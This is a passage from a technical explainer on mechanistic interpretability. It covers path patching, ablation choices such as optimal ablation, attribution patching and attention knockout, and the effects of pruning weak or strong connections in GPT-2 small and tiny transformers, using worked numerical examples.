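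The third run recomputes the MLPs between writer and reader, so path patching includes any influence the writer has on the reader through those MLPs. The five-step procedure above excludes it. Li and Janson use this stricter definition and treat MLPs as writers and readers too. They count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, including the 28,512 between heads.

The effect of a cut can depend heavily on which input of the receiving head (query, key or value) gets the altered signal. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help GPT-2 small with the IOI task through the values of the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues found that these heads also affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads, but with the opposite sign. Cutting all three inputs at once would mix the effect of losing a helpful connection with that of losing a harmful one.

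### Direct and total effect

Researchers measure the direct effect of a removal by holding later components fixed, and the total effect by letting them respond. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference through its own output, and a later head adds an extra 1.5 whenever the first one is missing. Removing the first head then lowers the logit difference by 2 directly, but by only 0.5 in total.

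To find the heads that act on the output directly, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output only along its direct path to the final residual stream and held all other heads fixed. Replacing the output of any of the three name movers caused a large drop in the logit difference, while replacing that of either negative name mover caused a large increase. In other experiments they recomputed the rest of the model after the replacement. They did this for the S-inhibition heads, for instance, because the later name movers depend on the earlier ones, and holding them fixed would have hidden that dependence.

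For a connection in the middle of the model, researchers must choose what to hold fixed both between the writer and the reader and after the reader. Path patching holds the heads between them fixed, which excludes routes through a third head, but lets everything after the reader respond. It therefore measures the total effect of changing one input to the reader. If a later head compensates for the reader, the connection will look unimportant even though the reader depends on it. Also measuring the change in the reader's attention helps distinguish such a connection from one the reader doesn't depend on. When Wang and colleagues patched the connections from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

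### Testing many paths at once

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from the input to the output. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running total. Written out in full, the network's output is

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

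In a normal run, the four labelled copies of $x$ are the same text, and each starts a different path. To change only what $f_0$ sends to $f_1$, researchers replace $x_3$ with another text and leave the other three copies alone. The first layer's direct contribution to the output, $f_0(x_1)$, does not change.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use this to test an explanation as a whole. They list the paths that the explanation treats as important, feed another text into all the others, and measure how far the output moves. If the explanation is right, it shouldn't move at all. Their score compares this change with the change when no path counts as important:

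$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with the listed paths intact}}{\text{average change with no listed paths}}$$

They tried it on induction in a small model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Here they replaced only paths through the two induction heads, so a score of 0% means the explanation does no better than treating those heads as irrelevant. In the standard account, the induction heads take their values and queries directly from the token embedding, and their keys depend only on the previous-token head. Tested separately, the claims about values, queries and keys explained 64%, 49% and 53% of the effect, but together they explained only 28%.

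The researchers then added paths where the account fell short. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so the induction heads also use information about the current token from their output. Adding the paths that carry a position's own token through the first layer, while restricting the key path to the token just before, raised the combined score to 49%. Allowing the match to cover the last three tokens raised it to 55%. One of the two induction heads also seemed to repeat certain earlier tokens whether or not the context matched, and adding the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%. The measure is strict because it counts any change in the loss on a token, even an improvement. Still, the results show that the textbook connection from a previous-token head to an induction head's keys is only part of what the induction heads use, even in a model with 16 heads.

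### Freezing attention

Pattern-preserving ablation removes a head without changing where later heads attend. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) describes it as two runs on the same text. The first run leaves the model intact and records the attention weights of every head. The second removes the chosen head and forces all the others to use the recorded weights. The removal can then change only the information that later heads move from the positions they attend to.

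Pattern-preserving ablation removes the head's V-composition, its direct effect on the output, and its effects through MLPs, but leaves the consequences of Q- and K-composition in place. In the small example above, the induction head would still give "sat" 88% of its attention after the previous-token head was ablated. This method can therefore make a previous-token head look almost irrelevant to induction. Full ablation, which sets the head's output to zero and lets attention patterns change as a result, would reveal its role. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much of a head's effect comes from changing where other heads attend.

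Aoyama and Wilcox found that the two methods gave similar results. They removed heads one at a time from small GPT-2 and Pythia models, and measured how well the models' word probabilities predicted human reading times. The methods could still give different results on a task that depends on K-composition.

### What to put in place of the signal

A replacement can lower performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the removed signal carried. Spoofing is damage from the replacement itself, which occurs when later components process the text as if it were a different text or receive a combination of signals that never came up in training. In their example, a model relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the model should give each answer a probability of one half,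 for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the replacement is the component's output on the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of one and the loss is infinite. The last row of the attention table above shows a milder case of spoofing, in which the head attends to the wrong token rather than dividing its attention evenly.

Setting the signal to zero, called zero ablation, removes all of it, including any constant part that later components rely on. If a head always writes roughly the same vector plus a small part that varies with the text, the model may fail because the constant vector is missing. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and suggested this as a possible reason.

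Averaging over a set of texts keeps what they have in common and removes only what varies, so the choice of texts determines what the knockout removes. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would preserve the information that one name is repeated, which is part of what the task requires. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

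Resampling replaces the component's output with its output on another text drawn at random. The replacement is a vector the component really produces, but it carries specific information about the wrong text. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little damage on a task where all prompts share one template and differ only in a noun and the years. It did much more damage on IOI, whose templates differ at almost every position.

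A counterfactual replacement comes from a text matched to the original, such as the IOI sentence with new names. This limits the damage from conflicting signals, but it leaves some information about the original text in place and requires two texts that line up token by token. Li and Janson point out that no such pair of texts exists for many questions. For example, "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" stop lining up after the second word, so the output for "city" would replace the output for "in".

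The choice of replacement can change what the experiment tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The organization estimates that 50-", using various numbers, and the model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. When they replaced the output of head 5.6 with its output on a prompt corrupted with random noise, the share fell to 82.5%. With its output on a prompt containing a different number, the share was 88.0%. Replacing the outputs of all the heads together lowered the share to 26.9% with noise but left it at 88.1% with a different number. They suggest that head 5.6 helps the model recognise that the prompt contains a number. The noise test reveals that role. In the other test every prompt contains a number, so it tests only whether the head carries information about which number it is.

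### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose to remove as much of the false damage as possible by choosing the best constant. If $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on text $x$, and $M(x; a)$ its prediction when the constant $a$ replaces the component's output, the optimal value is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the damaged model's prediction lies from the intact one, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts for the task. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the component's average output and improve it by gradient descent, the method that also trains the model's weights. The weights themselves stay fixed.

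No replacement that ignores the text can do less damage than $a^*$. Zero and the average are both constants, so neither can do less damage than the best constant, $a^*$. A resampled output is effectively a constant drawn at random, and the average damage over many draws can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Since $a^*$ also contains no information about the text, Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond what $a^*$ causes to spoofing.

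They compared six replacements on the IOI task by knocking out each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn, which removes whole components rather than single connections. Damage is the KL divergence between the damaged and intact models' predictions, which is zero if the two agree exactly. The third column gives the damage under optimal ablation as a percentage of the damage under each replacement, for the median component.

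| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this damage (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual average | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, replacing zero with a better constant removes about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Zero ablation also ranks components by importance differently from counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of only 0.590. Optimal and counterfactual ablation give nearly the same result for the typical component, but their averages differ by a factor of eight, so a small number of components must account for most of the gap.

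Optimal ablation also has weaknesses. Some components always carry exact information, so no constant is neutral for them. The search for the least harmful constant may also find one that activates an unused mechanism, which would make the removed part look less important than it is. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms for a complex task, because they would waste capacity. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are a reason to be less confident about that.

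To cut connections, they train one constant per writer and substitute it wherever they cut that writer's output. Cutting all of a writer's connections is then the same as removing the writer. Separate constants for each connection would also contain no information about the text, but they would add many trainable numbers and might let the damaged model compute more.

### The normalisation step

GPT-2 divides the stream by its standard deviation before every read, so removing one signal rescales all the others. Suppose the stream at some position has length 10 after its mean is subtracted. The writer contributed a vector of length 6, and the rest has length 8 and is perpendicular to it (8² + 6² = 10²). Removing the writer's part reduces the stream's length from 10 to 8 and shrinks the divisor by the same 20%, so the reader receives everything else 25% stronger. This happens even if the reader's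 matrices map the writer's directions to zero, so a connection with a composition score of zero can appear to have an effect. Removing a signal that mostly cancels others makes the stream longer and the remaining signals weaker.

One remedy is to keep the divisor from the intact run, as Chen and colleagues do when they score connections with UNPACK, so that the cut removes only the writer's signal. The alternative is to recompute the divisor, as Wang and colleagues do in path patching, which shows how the reader would respond to the altered stream. Both methods are valid, but they measure slightly different effects. The difference should be small for one head among many, and larger when researchers cut many connections at once. It also depends on the replacement, because a vector from another text usually has a similar length to the original and so leaves the divisor roughly unchanged, while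 a zero vector changes it more.

### Estimating all the cuts at once

Cutting each of the 28,512 connections between heads separately takes 28,512 extra runs for every text. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate based on gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which a measure, such as the logit difference, changes with each number inside the model. One backward pass through the model computes all the gradients together. If $w$ is the writer's output, $w'$ its replacement and $r$ the reader's input, then

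$$\text{estimated effect} = (w' - w)\cdot \nabla_r P$$

where $\nabla_r P$ is the gradient of the measure $P$ with respect to that input. At each position, every writer adds to the same input $r$, so a single gradient serves for all of them. The remaining work is one dot product per connection and position. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, puts the cost at two forward passes and one backward pass. It credits Syed and colleagues with applying the idea to connections, under the name edge attribution patching.

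The estimate assumes that the measure keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the replacement, but attention does not change at a constant rate. In the small example, "sat" scores 2 more than "cat" and receives 88% of the attention, which initially falls by about 0.105 for each unit of lost margin. The cut removes 2 units, so the estimated drop is 0.21, but the true drop is 0.38. The error gets much worse when attention is more concentrated. If the previous-token head had raised the margin to 8 instead, the estimated drop would be 0.003 and the true one 0.50, so an essential connection would appear to have almost no effect.

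Estimates can also be far too large. Suppose the margin is 0, so that attention is evenly split, and a resampled signal lowers the margin to −8. The gradient predicts that attention will fall by 2, but it can fall by at most 0.5.

According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, Hanna and colleagues used integrated gradients to improve the circuits that edge attribution patching finds. This method averages gradients at several points on the way from the original signal to the replacement, instead of using a single gradient at the starting point. In the example with a margin of 8, five evenly spaced points give an estimated drop of 0.4996, compared with a true drop of 0.4997. Each point requires one extra forward and backward pass.

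Redundancy remains a problem for both methods. Suppose two writers each raise the margin by 8, and either one is enough. Cutting one connection changes almost nothing, but cutting both reduces the attention to "sat" by half. The plain gradient is near zero for each connection and for the pair. If both signals fade out together, integrated gradients give each connection a drop of 0.25. The total for the pair is correct, but 0.25 is far more than the drop from cutting either connection alone. Gradient estimates are therefore more useful for choosing which connections to cut than as a replacement for cutting them.

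Li and Janson object more generally that any gradient is local and can misrepresent a highly nonlinear model, even when averaged over many texts. They also could not combine edge attribution patching with optimal ablation, because the best constants depend on which other connections are missing.

### Cutting attention between positions

"Attention knockout" usually refers to a different operation, which stops a head from moving information from one position in the text to another. Researchers set the head's attention score for the chosen position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. In the small example, blocking "sat" would send all the attention to "cat". If they instead set the weight to zero after the softmax, "cat" would stay at 12% and the head's output would be much weaker.

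An attention knockout blocks everything a head would have moved from a position, whichever components wrote it. Cutting a connection removes only one component's output from one of the head's inputs, and the head can still attend to any position. The two can have similar effects. The induction head gets nothing from "sat" if its attention there is blocked, and it may also fail to find "sat" if the previous-token head's output is removed from its keys, but only the second experiment shows where the match came from.

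In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed whole induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing a small share of these heads lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to near random guessing. Because a head may do other things besides induction, they also used attention knockout to block only the attention that follows the induction pattern, leaving the rest of the head working.

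Applying the same operation at every position can remove a whole head. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) follows Crosbie and Shutova in setting all of a head's scores to minus infinity for zero ablation, and to their mean for mean ablation. If all the scores in a row are equal, softmax spreads attention evenly, and the head still outputs an average of the value vectors at every position it can attend to. This differs from mean ablation in the IOI study, which replaces the head's output with an average taken over other texts.

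## What happens when the weakest connections are removed?

Connections that can be removed one at a time without noticeable harm may still matter together, because a model has thousands of them and small losses add up. Researchers at Anthropic have tested this on two very small transformers. In a model with two attention layers, Elhage and colleagues removed every V-composition path at once. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, scored the connections between tokens, features and predictions in a one-layer model and removed most of them, starting with the weakest.

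### Removing every path through two heads

Elhage and colleagues found no significant V-composition between the heads of their two-layer model, so they left it out of their explanation of how the model works. To check whether many weak V-connections could still matter in aggregate, they devised a test that removes them all.

The test relies on the fact that a model with only attention layers is a sum over paths once its attention weights are fixed:

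$$T = \mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_{h} A^{h}\otimes W_U W_{OV}^{h} W_E \;+\; \sum_{h_1,\,h_2} A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\otimes W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding, $W_U$ the unembedding and $A^h$ the attention pattern of head $h$. In each term, the factor before $\otimes$ moves information between positions ($\mathrm{Id}$ leaves it where it is), and the factor after $\otimes$ turns a token into logits. The direct path $W_U W_E$ passes through no head, so it can only capture which token tends to follow which. The other paths go through either one head or a first-layer head $h_1$ and then a second-layer head $h_2$. With 12 heads per layer, there would be one direct path, 24 single-head paths and 144 two-head paths.

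The model never computes a two-head path separately, so there is no stored value to set to zero. Elhage and colleagues get around this by running the model several times:

1. Run the intact model and store the attention weights of every head.
2. Run it again with those attention weights. Store each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. This gives the loss for the direct path alone.
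3. Run it again with the same attention weights, adding the outputs stored in step 2 to the stream. Store the outputs that the heads compute this time. This gives the loss for paths through at most one head.
4. Repeat step 3 with the newly stored outputs. This adds the two-head paths, which completes a two-layer model.

The drop in loss from one step to the next is the contribution of the paths with one more head.

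An example in which the stream holds a single number shows why this works. Suppose the embedding puts 1 into the stream, head A in layer 1 adds half of what it reads, and head B in layer 2 adds twice what it reads. In the intact model, A adds 0.5, B reads 1.5 and adds 3, and the stream ends at 4.5.

| Step | Added for A and B | Newly computed by A and B | Final stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 2 | 1 |
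| 3 | 0.5 and 2 | 0.5 and 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 and 3 | 0.5 and 3 | 4.5 |

The increase from 3.5 to 4.5 comes from the path through both heads (1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1). Pattern-preserving ablation also freezes attention, but Olsson and colleagues note that it changes one head at a time, whereas this method changes all of them at once and repeats the process. Removing head A by pattern-preserving ablation would lower the total from 4.5 to 3. This drop of 1.5 combines A's own contribution of 0.5 with the 1 that passes through both heads.

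The two-head paths made only a small difference to the loss, so Elhage and colleagues concluded that anyone trying to understand this model should focus on the direct path and the single-head paths, especially those through second-layer heads.

This method does not measure the effects of Q- or K-composition. Every step uses attention weights from the intact model, so the second-layer induction heads attend to the right token even in step 3, which is supposed to contain only single-head paths. They can find that token only because a previous-token head has altered the keys, so the method counts the benefit of a K-connection as part of an induction head's own contribution. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention that variants of the algorithm could isolate Q- or K-composition.

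The result also may not hold in deeper models, which have far more paths for V-composition. GPT-2 small has 9,504 paths through two heads and 380,160 through three. Elhage and colleagues speculate that such paths matter more in larger models.

### A small model as 331 million weights

Turner and colleagues worked at a much finer scale. They trained a one-layer transformer on English text and code. The model has four attention heads, an MLP with 1,024 neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, with about 2.9 million parameters in total. It has no normalisation, so each path between two nonlinear steps is an exact product of matrices.

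Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues therefore replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider network that they trained to reproduce the MLP's output from 4,096 units called features. Features tend to have clearer meanings than neurons. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the output exactly, so they added the error back as a correction, which they excluded from the scoring.

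They then multiplied out the matrices to get a separate virtual weight for every pair of units. The input units are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions in a text, 5,120 in all. Each of the four heads has its own set of the weights that involve attention.

| Type of virtual weight | Calculation | Number (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
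| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Input through a head to logit | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Input through a head to feature | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Query and key inputs to attention score | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |

These weights total about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. The model can't set them all independently. For example, a token has 4,096 direct weights to the logits, but only the 256 numbers in its embedding to control them. The vectors for different tokens must overlap, so training that strengthens a useful weight also changes others. Turner and colleagues use "interference weights" to mean virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

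### From "IN" to "utions"

One of their examples is the name of the neurotransmitter ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in capitals in the title of an academic paper in the training data. After the fragment "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" is to the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues argue that there would be no reason for such a large weight if training could adjust the virtual weights directly.

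The model correctly predicts "E" because three paths all raise it fairly strongly, giving it the highest total, though none of them raises it most. The direct path from the current token and its position contributes most to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION".

To find weights like the one for "utions", Turner and colleagues measure each weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the model's predictions, and helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is missing. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

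Effectiveness is an estimate, in nats, of the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit, and $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. The formula uses a variance because adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. For a weight $w$ that feeds a single logit $j$, it becomes

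$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source (1 if it is a token that is present, 0 if it is absent) and $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. Suppose the source is present. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million then scores about 0.0000045 nats, while a weight of only 0.5 to a token with a probability of 30% scores 0.026 nats, almost 6,000 times as much. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is ineffective for this reason. Its score is about three orders of magnitude below those of the most effective weights from "IN".

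Helpfulness also depends on which token actually comes next. If that token is $t$, removing a weight to logit $j$ changes the loss by

$$\Delta\ell = \log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if $j$ is the right token and 0 otherwise. Take the weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 30%. Removing it raises the loss by 0.37 nats if that token comes next and lowers it by 0.13 nats if another one does. The weight therefore helps on average only if the token comes next more than about 25% of the time. "utions" never follows "IN", so the loss falls slightly whenever removing its weight makes any difference.

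Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so a lot of text is needed to tell whether a weight helps overall. Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens. Computing helpfulness for every weight would take too much computation, so they estimated it for random samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and "utions" drops out of the top ranks. The top continuations are all in capitals, as expected after a capitalised fragment. Ranking by size fails here partly because the sizes are so similar. The median weight from "IN" to a logit is about a third of the largest, whereas the median effectiveness is one ten-thousandth of the largest.

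A feature's largest weights sometimes help the predictions. For example, one feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights go to tokens that encode the first bytes of Chinese characters. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some of the most harmful weights still rank among the helpful ones.

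### How much removal costs

Turner and colleagues removed weights in order from least to most effective and measured the loss on text they had not used for the ranking.

| Share removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

Guessing uniformly among 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model's loss is 3.38, so the weights together reduce the loss by 4.94 nats. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights undoes about 0.2% of that reduction, and removing 85% undoes about 1.4%. Predictions are much worse when only 1% of the weights remain, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original model.

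Removing the smallest weights first does far worse at every share removed, both overall and within each type of weight except negative weights from features to logits. This only appears to conflict with earlier pruning work, cited by Turner and colleagues, in which removing the smallest parameters and retraining eliminated about 90% of the parameters of vision models without hurting accuracy. Those parameters could change independently, and retraining let the remaining ones compensate. Virtual weights are products of shared matrices, and the model here was not retrained.

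The weights' effectiveness varies continuously, so there is no natural place to stop removing them. About 5% of the weights had an effectiveness of exactly zero on the text used for scoring. The rest of the 70% had some effect, even if tiny.

To see whether the effective weights are also the helpful ones, Turner and colleagues took 1,111 weights from across the ranking. The least effective had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every type of weight, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense for a model trained to minimise its loss, since training has a strong incentive to correct a harmful weight with a large effect and little incentive to correct one that barely changes the predictions. (The loss was still falling when training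 ended, so longer training might have corrected some of the harmful weights.)

### Why so many weights still help

In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful. Many of these estimates are too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but tens of percent of the weights help even when only the statistically clear cases are counted. Applied to the whole model, 47.6% would be about 158 million weights.

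The model can lose 70% of its weights with so little damage because most of the helpful ones help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% would preserve 99%. Many weights are harmful, but their combined harm in the sample was only about 8% of the helpful weights' combined benefit.

Turner and colleagues suspect that so many weights are helpful because tokens and features are the wrong units for describing the model. For example, the model might learn one rule, that a token which ends a word makes tokens which begin a word more likely. With 200 tokens of the first type and 1,000 of the second, this rule becomes 200,000 separate weights, each with a small benefit. Units such as parts of speech or languages might express it with a single weight. They therefore doubt that a better way of scoring the same weights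 would produce a much smaller model. They have not found better units, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a model must choose between two tokens, and 100 connections each add 0.04 to the right token's logit lead. The total lead is 4, which gives the right token a probability of 98% and a loss of 0.018 nats. Removing one connection raises the loss by only 0.0007 nats.

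| Connections removed | Remaining lead | Sum of the separate effects (nats) | Actual rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.96 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.037 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.675 |

Removing all 100 connections reduces the model to guessing, and the damage is about nine times what would be expected from removing each connection alone. Each single removal starts from a large lead, so a small reduction hardly matters. As the lead shrinks, each further removal does more damage.

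Effectiveness scores have a related problem because they depend on the square of the change in a logit. If ten weights each add 0.1 to the same logit, removing all of them changes it by 1. The effect on the predictions is then about 100 times that of removing one weight, or ten times the sum of the ten scores. If the weights add and subtract at random, their effects partly cancel, and the sum of the scores is a better estimate of the effect of removing them all.

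The figures from Turner and colleagues suggest that some of this reinforcement occurs in their model. Based on the highest effectiveness among the weights they had removed at 45%, 70% and 85%, the effectiveness scores of all the removed weights add up to at most 0.052 nats at 85%, but the loss rose by 0.070. The comparison is rough because effectiveness measures how much the predictions change, not whether they improve. Turner and colleagues also warn that removing several weights together can have nonlinear effects.

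Removing connections together can also do less damage than removing them one at a time would suggest. One feature in their model responds to newline tokens, and its largest positive weights come from position inputs. Position information also reaches it through the attention heads, and the two contributions almost cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by 0.993 on average, and their largest sum is about 30% of the input the feature needs to become active. Removing only one would leave the other unbalanced, which could disturb the feature more than removing both.

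### Connections between heads

Turner and colleagues studied a one-layer model, which has no connections between heads because heads in the same layer cannot affect each other. Their results therefore apply to such connections only by analogy. One connection in GPT-2 small is also a much larger unit than one of their weights. It can carry information in up to 64 directions, and cutting it may remove helpful and harmful signals together. Removing 70% of the connections between heads may therefore do more damage than the 0.01 nats that resulted from removing 70% of the virtual weights.

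There is some evidence that idle weights are common in larger models. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, where many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connected were never active together. But finding that a weight is idle on a set of texts is weaker evidence than removing it and measuring the loss.

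The comparison between ranking by size and ranking by effectiveness is more likely to apply to heads. Like raw size, the composition score depends only on the weights. It also fails to identify connections that carry nothing, because even avoidant pairs usually overlap almost as much as they would by chance. Cutting the lowest-scoring connections would therefore remove some that carry real signals along with those that carry none. Ranking connections by their measured effects should be safer.

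Query-key weights show another way in which a connection's strength can mislead. If removing such a weight lowers a head's attention score for position $k$, Turner and colleagues give the change in the head's direct contribution to the logits as

$$\alpha\,(v_k - \bar{v})$$

where $v_k$ is what the head would contribute if it attended only to position $k$, $\bar{v}$ is what it contributes in the intact model, and $\alpha$ depends on the size of the weight and the attention to $k$. If $v_k$ equals $\bar{v}$, the change is zero however much attention moves. The same reasoning applies to a K-connection between two heads. It can strongly affect where the reader attends and still be harmless to remove, as long as the positions involved supply the same information.

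No published experiment appears to have ranked the connections between heads in a multi-layer model, by composition score or by measured effect, and then cut them both weakest first and strongest first while tracking the loss on ordinary text. Wang scores every connection in seven models, but his knockouts remove whole heads or directions of the residual stream. Researchers looking for circuits remove low-ranked connections, but they judge the result on one task at a time.

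The nearest evidence comes from removing whole heads. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 by a pairwise version of the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing credit for a joint result among the contributors. It then removes the lowest-ranked heads in each layer and measures perplexity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

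| Share of heads removed | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 0 |
| Lowest-ranked 5% | 30.1 | 0.06 |
| Lowest-ranked 10% | 31.6 | 0.11 |
| Lowest-ranked 20% | 33.4 | 0.16 |
| Random 20% | about 38.0 | 0.29 |

Removing the lowest-ranked 20% of heads in every layer still does considerable damage, though only slightly more than half as much as removing 20% at random. The ranking is less reliable at lower shares, since random removal sometimes did less damage when no more than about 12% of the heads were removed. Removing 20% of the heads in every layer cuts about 36% of the connections between heads, because a connection survives only if both of its heads do. It also removes the heads' effects on the MLPs and the output, so the result doesn't show how much of the damage came from the lost connections.

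Comparing removals from each end of a ranking is more informative than removing only the weakest parts. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that removes whole heads cumulatively from the top of a ranking, from the bottom or in random order, and compares accuracy on GSM8K as heads are removed. The ranking uses a measure of how heads combine information, which is unrelated to the composition score. If a ranking reflects importance, accuracy should fall fastest when the highest-ranked heads are removed first and slowest when the lowest-ranked are removed first, with random removal in between. The same design would work for connections, although the random order would need to contain similar proportions of Q-, K- and V-connections.

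Testing connections one at a time beforehand would require great precision. The weakest 70% of the connections in GPT-2 small number about 20,000. For the total increase in loss to stay below 0.01 nats, each cut could add only 0.0000005 nats on average, assuming that the effects add up. An experiment on a few hundred sentences could easily miss an effect a thousand times larger, and 20,000 effects of that size would add up to 10 nats, almost as much as the loss from guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,000 tokens.

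## What happens when a single strong connection is removed?

Cutting a strong connection does the most damage when the model has no other route for the same information. In a transformer with only two heads, one cut can reduce accuracy to zero. In GPT-2 small, several heads often send similar signals to the same later head, so removing one signal usually has a modest effect. For one head, removing an incoming signal makes the model favour the right answer more strongly.

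### A model with three connections

The smallest transformer with connections between heads has two layers and one head in each. Its three connections run from the first head to the queries, keys and values of the second. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) studies a model of this kind trained on a symbolic version of the IOI task. The model has no MLPs or normalisation, and its residual stream holds eight numbers at each position.

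Each sequence contains a start marker, two different names, one of those names again and an end marker. At the end marker, the model must predict the name that occurred only once. Six names form 30 ordered pairs, and either name in a pair can be the repeated one, so there are 60 sequences. Adhikari trained the model on all of them, so the experiment can show how the model solves these sequences but not whether its solution would work on others.

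Adhikari cut each connection by subtracting the first head's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values. This does not rescale the other signals, because the model has no normalisation. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the intact model gets all 60 sequences right.

| Connection cut | Drop in accuracy | Sequences lost |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | about 100% | 60 |
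| V-composition | about 93.33% | 56 |
| K-composition | about 26.67% | 16 |

A model that identified the two names but not which one was repeated would still be right about half the time. Adhikari found roughly this behaviour in a model with a single head. Cutting the Q- or V-connection makes the model almost always wrong, so these cuts must not only delete information but also give the second head misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

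The attention patterns suggest how this could happen with the V-connection. At the repeated name, the first head attends more to the other name, which is the right answer, and can add information about it to the stream. The second head, at the end marker, attends partly to the repeated name and can read this information there. Without the first head's output in its values, the second head would get only the repeated name from that position, and copying that name gives the wrong answer. Adhikari did not test this explanation.

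The accuracy figures show that the model depends far more on V-composition than on K-composition, although the paper's abstract says the composition happens "primarily through query-key interactions". The first head's output seems to affect both where the second head attends and what it copies from there.

The task does not require any of these connections. Adhikari also trained a model with two heads in a single layer, where neither can affect the other, and it solved the task perfectly. So the cuts show what this particular model relies on, and another training run might produce one that relies on different connections. Adhikari suggests that training finds a solution with composition more easily than one in which two heads write to separate subspaces.

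### One direction out of 64

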